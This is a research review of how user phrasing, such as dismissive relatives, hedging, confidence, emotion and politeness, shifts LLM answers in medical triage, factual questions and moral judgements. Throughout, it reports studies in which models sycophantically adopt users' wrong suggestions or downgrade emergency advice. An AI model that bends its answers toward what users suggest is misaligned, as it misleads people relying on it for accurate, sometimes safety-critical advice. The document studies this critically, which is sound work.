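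Physicians had agreed on a single correct answer for half the vignettes. The other half were borderline, and the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The remark had a statistically significant effect only in the borderline cases, where the recommendation differed from ChatGPT Health's baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without the remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with it (13.3%).

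Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Without the remark, the odds of a changed recommendation were 8 to 232, and with it they were 32 to 208. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{32/208}{8/232} \approx 4.5$$

The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within each case, and some cases change much more easily than others. For example, if a tenth of cases have a one-in-three chance of changing and the rest never change, a remark that multiplies the odds by 11.7 raises the chance in the first group to 85%. But the overall share of changed answers rises only from 3.3% to 8.5%, an odds ratio of 2.7. In the actual test, changed answers were four times as common with the remark,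 not 4.5 or 11.7 times.

The 11.7 counts changes towards both more and less urgent care, though heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reported it as a shift towards less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Those 40 include 8 that occurred without the remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 that occurred with it were towards less urgent care.

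Dismissive remarks led to more urgent advice surprisingly often. One reviewer described the remarks as "false reassurance/alarm". If some did express alarm, that could explain the mixed results, but the paper's abstract mentions only friends and family who minimised the symptoms. Alternatively, the chatbot's replies may sometimes have contradicted the dismissive opinion.

There is little sign that the remark made the advice unsafe. Only 3 of the 480 answers to borderline cases, with or without the remark, recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

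### Whether a relative's opinion is style or information

If the man with chest pain writes "my sister says it's nothing", he adds another person's opinion without hedging or showing emotion. That opinion changes the content of his message, so if a model answers differently because of it, the difference does not count as sensitivity to style under the definition used for the rewrite experiments.

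The sister's opinion should count according to what she knows. If she is in the room, she can see whether he looks pale or is struggling to breathe, so her lack of concern is weak evidence against both, but she can't see whether an artery in his heart is narrowing. In a borderline case, a chatbot could defensibly let her opinion decide between two acceptable levels of urgency, but it would be wrong to let her opinion outweigh pain that comes on with effort.

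A follow-up experiment could vary what the relative has seen. One version might say that the sister is sitting beside him, and another that she has only read a text message about the pain. If her opinion lowered the urgency of the chatbot's answer equally in both versions, the chatbot would be following that opinion without accounting for how much she had seen.

The ChatGPT Health test can't show how the patient's own tone affects the advice. The prompts were forms with labels such as "Symptoms" and "History", and the researchers told the reviewers they had not tried other wording.

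### How the answer format changes the error rate

The finding that attracted the most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. In a response published by Pulse Today, a news site for health professionals, OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The 52% comes from four vignettes, which describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements. Each vignette had 16 variants, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the resulting 64 cases, 28 of them about asthma. In an additional test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it gave the right answer all 128 times.

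One of the journal's reviewers objected that 960 prompts do not amount to 960 tests when the variations hardly change the output. This is a fair criticism of the emergency rate, which was calculated from variants of just two illnesses.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the error rate was due to the format of the test. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first experiment, they gave five models an asthma case of their own 25 times in each of two formats. These are the numbers of answers that recommended emergency care:

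| Model | One of four letters | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

The medical content was identical, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 correct answers to 25 when it could answer in its own words. An earlier version of the paper took results like these to mean that natural conversation rescues the models' triage. A second experiment, which used the 60 original vignettes and six models, did not bear this out:

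| Wording of the case | Answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text made the emergency results look worse. A typical reply to the diabetic case told the patient to check his glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. Two language models then converted each reply into a single letter. They often chose C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", because they had been told to ignore conditional advice. For the rewritten emergencies, every free-text answer counted as under-triage was a C. A physician who reviewed two of these answers thought C was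 appropriate and the advice was safe.

About 60% of the free-text replies to the rewrites made the advice to seek more urgent care conditional on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked the patient a question. In an ordinary conversation, the patient would answer and the chatbot could revise its advice, but a single-message test leaves out this exchange, whatever its format.

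### What the format problem does to the evidence on wording

The replication undermines the 52% figure as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It also means that experiments on tone should use the same answer format for every version of a prompt. If a researcher compared a plain prompt answered by letter with an emotional one answered in prose, the format could easily produce the whole difference in results.

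This criticism applies less to the effect of the dismissive remark, because ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter whether or not the remark was present. The format may still have changed the size of the effect, because a small influence can change the recorded answer when the model is forced to choose.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested two models on the symptoms-only asthma and diabetes vignettes, using all 16 variants of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, with or without the remark. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the diabetic patient in 8 of 8 variants without the remark but only 1 of 8 with it. For the asthma patient, it did so in 5 of 8 variants without the remark and 2 of 8 with it.

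The diabetes result is the most worrying from either test because the remark nearly always removed a recommendation for emergency care that the original physicians considered necessary. But it comes from only 16 answers to a single vignette. Claude also failed to recommend emergency care in one further run without the remark, so the 8 out of 8 may overstate how consistently it gave that advice when the remark was absent. The two models responded differently, which suggests that some models are more susceptible to dismissive remarks than others.

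The patient-style rewrites also provide some evidence about tone, although they weren't intended to test it. In the published example, the original patient has been "very thirsty", while the rewritten one has been "extremely thirsty" and is worried that the results might mean something serious. When the models had to answer with a letter, accuracy was 2.6 points higher for the rewrites than for the originals. In emergency cases, the models under-triaged in 10 of 48 answers to the rewrites and 8 of 48 answers to the originals. A more personal and sometimes anxious style therefore did little harm to overall accuracy. The comparison isn't a clean test of style, because the original prompt also asked for an explanation and a confidence score, and individual answers can change even when overall accuracy is steady.

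After a physician checked the 60 rewrites, the researchers replaced eight, four of which had softened the signs of urgency. A language model asked to imitate a patient may therefore make the illness sound milder as well as the language more natural.

Newer chatbots still make triage errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its answers to respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These figures give a rough baseline for the errors that wording could add to, but they do not measure how much the patient's tone affects the advice.

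### How people write to chatbots

Researchers or language models wrote all the messages in these tests, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had people write their own in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

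When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than people without a chatbot at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

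Part of the problem was that people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that gave only some of the information needed. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Missing facts probably hinder good advice more than an occasional "maybe" does, though the two may occur together if people who are unsure what matters both hedge more and say less.

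Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. A chatbot told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Small differences in wording or randomness in the models' replies may have caused the different advice. Sending each message several more times would help to tell which.

The trial also casts doubt on using language models to imitate patients. When GPT-4o played the participants, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human rate. Its results also varied much less, with all ten attempts right or all ten wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model. Its accuracy on a scenario only weakly predicted people's accuracy. Language models also write most of the hedged and emotional rewrites in this field, so these may differ from what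 people write in ways that affect the advice.

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, studied what people had asked chatbots about their health. They filtered two large public collections of conversations down to about 11,000 in English, containing 25,000 user messages. The average message was 24 tokens long, about the length of the plain message from the man with chest pain. Test cases are usually much longer. The published patient-style rewrite of the diabetic case, for instance, includes a dozen measurements and test results. In a 24-token message, a single "sort of" or "really scared" makes up a larger share of the text, and the model has fewer facts to weigh against it.

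About 2% of the conversations contained a message that expressed disagreement or negative emotion, and 1.2% contained a positive message. These figures probably understate how often frightened people consult chatbots. The language model that labeled the messages may not have counted mildly worried questions as emotional, and the researchers point out that people are likely to hold back if they know their conversations will go into a public dataset. Many of the questions were requests for general information, which give little reason for alarm.

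People who are seriously ill may write differently. Narayan and colleagues cite research in which up to 28% of patients with unruptured aneurysms had anxiety. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the 25 patients who kept diaries for four weeks used chatbots for emotional support as well as information.

Leading questions were much more common than open emotion. About 23% of the messages that asked about treatment suggested a particular answer, for example by asking whether a certain drug would work instead of which drug would be best. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions, and both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18 of them. If real conversations resemble this collection, chatbots receive leading questions far more often than openly emotional messages.

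Neither study measured whether natural differences in writing style change the advice. Paruchuri and colleagues did not analyse the chatbots' replies, partly because some of the conversations were years old. Bean and colleagues did not separate the participants' tone from the facts they supplied. Eileen Pan's gender experiment with GPT-4 comes closest to measuring this, but its results could reflect what women and men asked about as much as how they wrote.

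The trial's data would allow a more direct test. Bean and colleagues have published the conversations, including 600 with each chatbot across the same ten scenarios. Researchers could mark the hedges and emotional wording in each opening message, list the symptoms it mentions, and compare the advice given to people who reported the same symptoms in different styles. They could also reverse the usual rewrite experiment by removing hedges from real messages, which would show how a model responds to the hedges people actually use. This experiment would show less about fear, because the participants were describing an illness they had read about and had no reason to be afraid.

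## Hedged and confident suggestions from the user

People who ask chatbots about their health often suggest an answer, with varying degrees of certainty. The man with chest pain might write "I think it might be indigestion" or "it's definitely indigestion". Either way, he is offering an explanation rather than describing a symptom, and hedging an explanation can help him.

A sycophantic chatbot can agree with the hedged message and still send him for a heart test, because it only has to accept that indigestion is possible. It would have to contradict him to recommend the same test after the confident message.

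Giving more weight to a confident user is sometimes reasonable. On subjects people know something about, those who are sure are presumably right more often than those who are guessing. But the man's certainty about his chest pain is weak evidence unless he has a reason for it, such as a recent test.

### Certainty in an unfinished sentence

In an early experiment on expressions of certainty, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, took trivia questions and added the beginning of an answer for the model to complete, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". They wrote 50 of these openings, some hedged, some confident ("I'm certain it's") and some citing a source ("Wikipedia says it's"). They used 200 questions from each of three collections, plus 53 about capital cities.

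The researchers thought that confident openings, if they made any difference, would probably produce better answers. Instead, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after openings that expressed uncertainty and 40% after those that expressed certainty. On one set of trivia questions, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with no opening.

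Verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true, caused much of the gap. On the capital city questions, GPT-3 scored 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other openings. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, a better model, which was right 82% of the time after hedges and 79% after confident phrases.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the text that models learn from. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "it must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "maybe it's" were more common in answers, appearing 436 times per million words compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often soften it out of politeness. A model that imitates this text might therefore be less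 likely to follow "I'm sure it's" with a correct answer.

The same idea could explain why "I'm 100% sure" tended to do worse than "I'm 90% sure". In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the training text, only 3 expressed complete certainty, and 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure". This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing a model's training data.

The experiment doesn't show that users should hedge their suggestions, because the model was only finishing a sentence and had no suggested answer to agree with. In later experiments, the prompts suggest an answer and vary how sure the user sounds.

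### Naming an answer

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open-weight models about 42,600 factual questions, first without a suggestion and then with a right or wrong one from the user. They worded the suggestion in 21 ways, including "I am very sure that the answer is X" and "I am not very sure that the answer is X".

The unsure version was the least persuasive, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The three features that mattered most were the user's certainty, whose opinion it was, and whether the user presented it as shared with the model. Asking "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" cut average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong, though Seo and colleagues point out that "we" may lead a model to role-play instead of answering. Claiming to be an expert made a difference of at most 2 percentage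 points.

"I am not very sure that the answer is X" is an unusually weak suggestion because it can mean the speaker doubts X. An ordinary hedge such as "I think it might be X" would probably persuade models more often.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used more natural wording and three levels of certainty. In one test, six models read Reddit posts about personal conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. The user added "I think maybe", "I think probably" or "I'm certain" to a verdict, or to its opposite. The researchers then compared how often the model gave that verdict in the two cases:

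$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{user suggests it})+\tau}{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{user suggests the opposite})+\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ is one in a million and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the suggestion had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model gave the verdict ten times as often when the user suggested it.

Scores generally rose with the user's certainty. For plain statements about the Reddit posts, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.54, 0.68 and 0.70 at the three levels of certainty. When the user hedged with "maybe", the model was about 3.5 times as likely to give a verdict the user thought was right as one the user thought was wrong. When the user was certain, it was 5 times as likely. Hedging reduced the model's tendency to agree with the user, but most of that tendency remained.

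Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. On debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter, it tended to move away from the user's view when the user was certain.

Some of the larger scores are misleading. Mistral's highest was 5.97, which would mean a nearly million-fold difference. With 500 questions, a score that high is possible only if the model never chose the option the user had rejected, leaving only $\tau$ in the denominator. If it had chosen that option once, the score would have been about 2.7.

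Bhalla and Gligorić argue that a user's certainty adds no evidence, so a model that changes its answer because of it is being sycophantic. This is a fair description of moral disputes between strangers, but it is less convincing for factual questions, where a person's confidence can be a sign of knowledge.

Whether the user names an answer may matter more than how confidently they state it. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the user's stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from the particular answer the user names. It finds that, for short factual questions, the named answer accounts for almost all of the effect. If so, someone who wants an independent opinion would do better to leave out their guess than to hedge it.

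### When a hedge costs accuracy

A hedge also makes a correct suggestion less persuasive. Seo and colleagues report how often a suggestion changed a model's original answer, averaged over models and topics:

| User's suggestion | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.5% | 52.8% |
| Wrong | 19.5% | 9.6% |

The 4.5% is a useful control because it covers cases where a model gave up a correct answer after the user supplied that same answer. Some of the 19.5% therefore probably comes from adding a sentence to the prompt, regardless of its content.

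Suppose a model answers 57 of 100 questions correctly on its own, the average in this experiment. At these rates, correct suggestions would raise its score to about 77, and wrong ones would lower it to about 50. The gain is nearly three times the loss, so suggestions improve accuracy overall if the user is right more than about a quarter of the time. If hedging weakens both effects by the same proportion, a user who is right more often than that gets fewer correct answers by hedging.

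But someone who wants a second opinion learns nothing new from an answer that is right only because they supplied it. And wrongly confirming a patient's guess that chest pain is indigestion is far worse than failing to confirm that guess when it is correct. Patients therefore have good reason to hedge their own explanations, even if hedging makes the average answer slightly less accurate.

### Wrong opinions from other doctors

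In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models medical exam questions and told them that other physicians doubted the correct answer. The assertive version said the physicians "ruled out" that answer, and the hedged version said they "considered that the answer might not be" that option. The researchers also varied whether they described the physicians as novices or experts, and whether they told the model it was a medical assistant or a medical expert.

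As with the relatives who played symptoms down in the ChatGPT Health test, the opinion came from a third person. Tone had the largest effect of the three factors, and assertive opinions caused more errors than hedged ones. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Response to the wrong opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most affected, especially by assertive wording |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Second most affected, with very large falls after assertive wording |
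| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Less affected than Sonnet, and sensitive to both tone and expertise |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | More affected than Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Less affected than Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Llama-3 8B | Little affected by tone, but sensitive to the physician's expertise |
| Llama-3 Med42 8B, tuned for medicine | Still affected by tone, with less difference between novice and expert |
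| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Least affected, but also the least accurate |

The drops were larger on Medbullets, a harder set of questions, than on MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. Telling the models that they were medical experts reduced the effect of the wrong opinion, although it made little difference for the open models.

Tone may affect answers partly because the model is following an instruction. Every prompt told the model to "choose the correct answer accordingly", which means avoiding an answer that other physicians have ruled out but still allows one they only think might be wrong. A patient who says "it's definitely indigestion" isn't giving the model that instruction.

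The appendix lists the "ruled out" prompts as hedged and the "might not be" prompts as definitive, the reverse of the main text. This is probably a labelling mistake, because the example illustrated in the paper labels them correctly. But if the analysis contains the same mistake, the main finding would be reversed. The researchers have released their code, so someone could check.

Some of the small models became more accurate after the wrong opinion. Lim and colleagues attribute this mainly to confused reasoning, but their example suggests a simpler reason in at least one case. The question asks which of five drugs is *not* likely to have caused a man's symptoms, and the answer is bromocriptine. The prompt, which was meant to mislead, says that expert physicians "ruled out" bromocriptine. Llama-3 interpreted this as ruling it out as a cause, which makes it the correct choice.

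Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*, used clearer prompts in which another physician named a specific wrong option and said either "I think the answer is probably A" or "I am confident the answer is A". They tested only two small medical models, which were particularly sensitive to whether the physician was a novice or an expert. This fits the earlier finding that expertise influenced open models more than commercial ones, and Seo and colleagues' finding that an outside expert's opinion was persuasive even though users' claims about their own expertise made little difference.

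With more reasoning, the two models could recover roughly the accuracy they had on MedQA without the misleading comment, but a substantial gap remained on a much harder exam. Difficulty also mattered for general knowledge. When users suggested a wrong answer to a geography question, the models tested by Seo and colleagues switched away from 43% of their correct answers on the hardest questions and 11% on the easiest.

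### Whether better models are easier to sway

Lim and colleagues conclude that the more capable commercial models are more vulnerable to confident misinformation, possibly because their training rewards pleasing the user. But a model that starts at 90% accuracy can also fall much further than one that starts at 50% and often guesses.

Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the questions that a model first answered correctly. On that measure, larger models resisted wrong suggestions better than smaller ones, and most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters. The larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models with simulated patients who had biased beliefs about their illness, and the less capable models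 also lost the most accuracy. So models probably don't generally become easier to mislead as they improve.

### Opposite questions about the same evidence

A question can favour an answer even if the user doesn't claim to believe it. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *This Treatment Works, Right?* with 6,614 pairs of questions about medical treatments. Each pair had a positive question ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Some questions mentioned the opinion of a friend, a doctor or an AI. The researchers did not vary how certain the user sounded.

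Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions using the same summaries of clinical trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each answer and recorded whether it said the treatment made the outcome higher, lower or no different, or that the effect was uncertain. For a baseline, the researchers asked the positive question twice. These are the percentages of pairs in which the two conclusions agreed:

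| Questions | Same framing | Opposite framing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2 | 72.0 | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 | 3.0 |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4 | 70.7 | 7.7 |

The framing effect is statistically clear but small compared with the baseline. Conclusions differed in 23.8% of pairs even when the question was identical, so about 85% of the disagreement under opposite framing would have occurred anyway. The disagreements can also include answers that don't contradict each other, because "higher" and "uncertain" count as different conclusions.

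The agreement rates also don't show that the models told users what they wanted to hear, because they don't measure whether positive questions produced more favourable conclusions than negative ones. The models might simply answer awkward questions like "Does X not work for Y?" less consistently. Asking the negative question twice would test this, but the baseline used only positive questions.

The larger effect in conversations is more worrying. In the positive version, the user asked how effective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's success and good reviews online. The third message was "This means I should get X, that's safe right?" In the fourth, the user thanked the chatbot and said they would go ahead "as you recommended", whatever it had said. The negative version followed the same script with the opposite slant. The gap between answers to the two versions generally widened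 as the conversation went on, except with GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models.

Yun and colleagues attribute this to repeated persuasion. However, the later messages also put more pressure on the model than the first, and each reply could build on the model's earlier ones. Repeating the same mildly leading question four times would show the effect of repetition alone.

Plain language didn't make the models more susceptible to framing. The researchers rewrote two of the question types at about the reading level of a ten-year-old, changing "uterine carcinosarcoma" to "womb cancer", for example. Opposite framing reduced agreement by 3.6 points in plain language and 4.6 points in technical language, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the models had the same trial summaries in both cases. A chatbot that searches for its own evidence might find different documents for "womb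 cancer", and this test could not detect any effect of that.

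## Emotional wording in benchmark questions and everyday tasks

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly tested emotional wording on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Adding a sentence expressing fear or anger usually changes a model's accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. Triage decisions look more sensitive, since "colorful" rewrites changed 5% to 13% of them beyond the resampling baseline. At least part of this difference arises because the benchmark experiments measure changes in overall accuracy, while the triage experiments count changed decisions.

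### Emotional appeals and rude prompts

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on six models. The researchers added one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to the end of a prompt, a technique they called EmotionPrompt. They reported relative gains of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

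Those figures come from whichever sentence did best. The paper's average scores show how much that matters:

| Tasks | No emotional sentence | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, with worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, prompts written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
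| BIG-Bench, prompts written by a model | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

On the BIG-Bench scale, guessing scores 0 and human experts score 100. The 115% gain is the average of a 17% gain with the human-written prompts and a 213% gain with the machine-written ones, whose original scores were barely above guessing. Choosing the best of 11 sentences after seeing the results also inflates the gain. If no sentence had any effect and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best sentence would still beat the original prompt by about 3 points on average.

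Two studies of politeness reached opposite conclusions. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Its English test was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 scored 60% with the politest wording and 52% with the rudest, while Llama 2 fell from 55% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored about 76% with both. But *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o did better with rude prompts, scoring 84.8% on "very rude" ones and 80.8% on "very polite" ones. The test had 50 questions, so the gap amounted to two answers.

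The advantage of rudeness disappeared in a larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). On the same 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. On 570 MMLU questions, it scored between 79.3% and 81.3% across seven tones, from flattery to threats. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three other models on six MMLU subjects. Only 4 of its 54 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

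In the larger study, tone affected two small models much more. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% on neutral prompts but 71.2% after threats, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 73.0% on polite prompts but 60.5% after flattery. Both models had to answer with a single letter. In a follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) told them to reason step by step, and the gap between the best and worst tones shrank to 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano and 3.0 for Flash Lite. Reasoning before answering may have made the models less sensitive to tone, but the researchers had also rewritten the threats and flattery, which could explain some of the change.

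In the follow-up, answer length varied by up to 44% between tones. The rude prompt told the model not to "give any extra text", which could also explain the difference.

Tone may matter more when the answer is a piece of writing. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) scored 22,500 open-ended answers on qualities such as clarity and depth, and politeness raised the average score by up to 11%. The best style depended on the model and the language. Deference worked best in Hindi and assertiveness in Spanish. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel and Liang, 2026), positive emotional wording made answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic.

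### Six emotions before an unchanged question

The broadest test of prompts that express a user's own feelings is *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-4o write a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and placed it before an unchanged question. A question about saving for a holiday, for example, began with "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature zero on six benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense, general reasoning and social situations.

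Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On the arithmetic problems, where the three models started at 94% to 95%, no emotion changed any model's score by more than half a point. GPT-OSS, a fourth model tested only on arithmetic, lost up to 1.8 points. Scores on the medical exam questions were about as stable, and scores on the common-sense questions tended to fall slightly.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the strength of the emotion on the medical questions, from "I am afraid" to "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Only the intensifier changed, which makes this an unusually clean test of its effect. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the wording got stronger, but not for every model or emotion. The test didn't cover intensifiers that also describe a symptom, as in "it hurts terribly".

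Four graduate students wrote their own sentences for 250 medical questions to check whether GPT-4o's dramatic style had affected the results. For one question, the student wrote "I'm really worried about this medical situation", while GPT-4o's sentence included "absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision". Qwen3's accuracy was similar with both kinds of sentence. Only 219 of the questions had usable answers, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of a few points.

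Accuracy varied more on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. The same emotion could help one model and hurt another, and no emotion was consistently best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a writer's emotion interacts with questions that already require reasoning about other people, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

They also trained a small network to pick the most helpful emotion for each question, and it did better than using one fixed emotion did on average. They take this as evidence that emotion has a real effect that differs from question to question. However, the network may have learned only which emotion worked best on each benchmark overall. Comparing the network with the single emotion that worked best on the training questions would show whether it had learned more than that.

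### Praise, blame and anger in a work task

Benchmarks don't cover the irritated user who wants a better draft. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, asked people to write a public statement with GPT-4o for a toy company facing complaints that a product had harmed children's health. After the first draft, each participant asked for improvements twice, while praising the model, blaming it, showing anger or staying neutral. Four raters scored how much the draft improved on a scale from 1 to 5:

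| Tone | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| Neutral | 2.84 |

Praise and anger both did significantly better than the neutral tone, but the difference for blame could be due to chance. These effects are large compared with those on benchmarks, but they may not be due to tone alone, because the participants wrote their own messages. An angry person may be more likely to say what is wrong with a draft, which would help in any tone. Bernays and colleagues adjusted for message length but not for the changes people asked for. The raters also checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion, so they could probably tell which group a conversation belonged to, although the paper describes them as blind to it.

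The second task was an ethical dilemma in which a company could warn its customers, which might bankrupt it and eliminate 200 jobs, or stay silent and leave the public at risk. GPT-4o itself scored how strongly each answer favoured the public and the company. The overall differences between tones were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053 for the public-interest scores and 0.056 for the company-interest scores).

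The paper is inconsistent about what those differences were. According to its results section, anger made the answers favour the public less (2.65 against 3.36 for neutral) and blame made them favour the company less (1.08 against 1.78). According to its abstract, anger reduced the emphasis on the company and blame increased the emphasis on the public. The scores are also doubtful, because the 1.08 is reported with a standard deviation of 0.99, but on a scale from 1 to 5 the standard deviation for that average can be at most about 0.56. This part of the experiment is therefore poor evidence that emotion changes ethical advice in any particular direction.

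### Moral judgements about personal conflicts

A much larger experiment on moral judgement gives clearer results. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the posts, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged them. The verdict could be that the writer was at fault, the other party, everyone or no one, or that the post didn't give enough information. The table shows how often an edit changed the verdict:

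| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as mentioning the weather | 7.5% |
| Writer expresses self-doubt ("I feel like I messed up here") | 10.5% |
| Writer defends themselves ("I don't think I did anything wrong here") | 11.0% |
| Writer reports that others blame them | 11.6% |
| Writer reports that others support them | 9.1% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's slang | 21.3% |
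| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |

Self-doubt changed verdicts only 3 percentage points more often than trivial edits did. Even trivial edits seem to change a few verdicts, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider their effect no larger than random variation, because the models' verdicts varied between runs in 8.3% of cases. That figure counts every post on which *any* of three runs differed, while the table compares a single run with the majority of three. The baseline would probably be between 3% and 5.5% if it were measured the same way as the table.

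Self-defence tended to backfire, raising the share of verdicts against the writer by 1.9 points. A sycophantic model would have sided with the writer more often. But some of these edits also removed evidence. One published example deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", and a writer who shows no remorse may deserve a harsher verdict.

Retelling the story had by far the largest effect of any edit. The instructions to the models apparently varied with the format too, which may account for some of that effect. Instructions do affect verdicts, since asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts.

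### Why triage looks more sensitive

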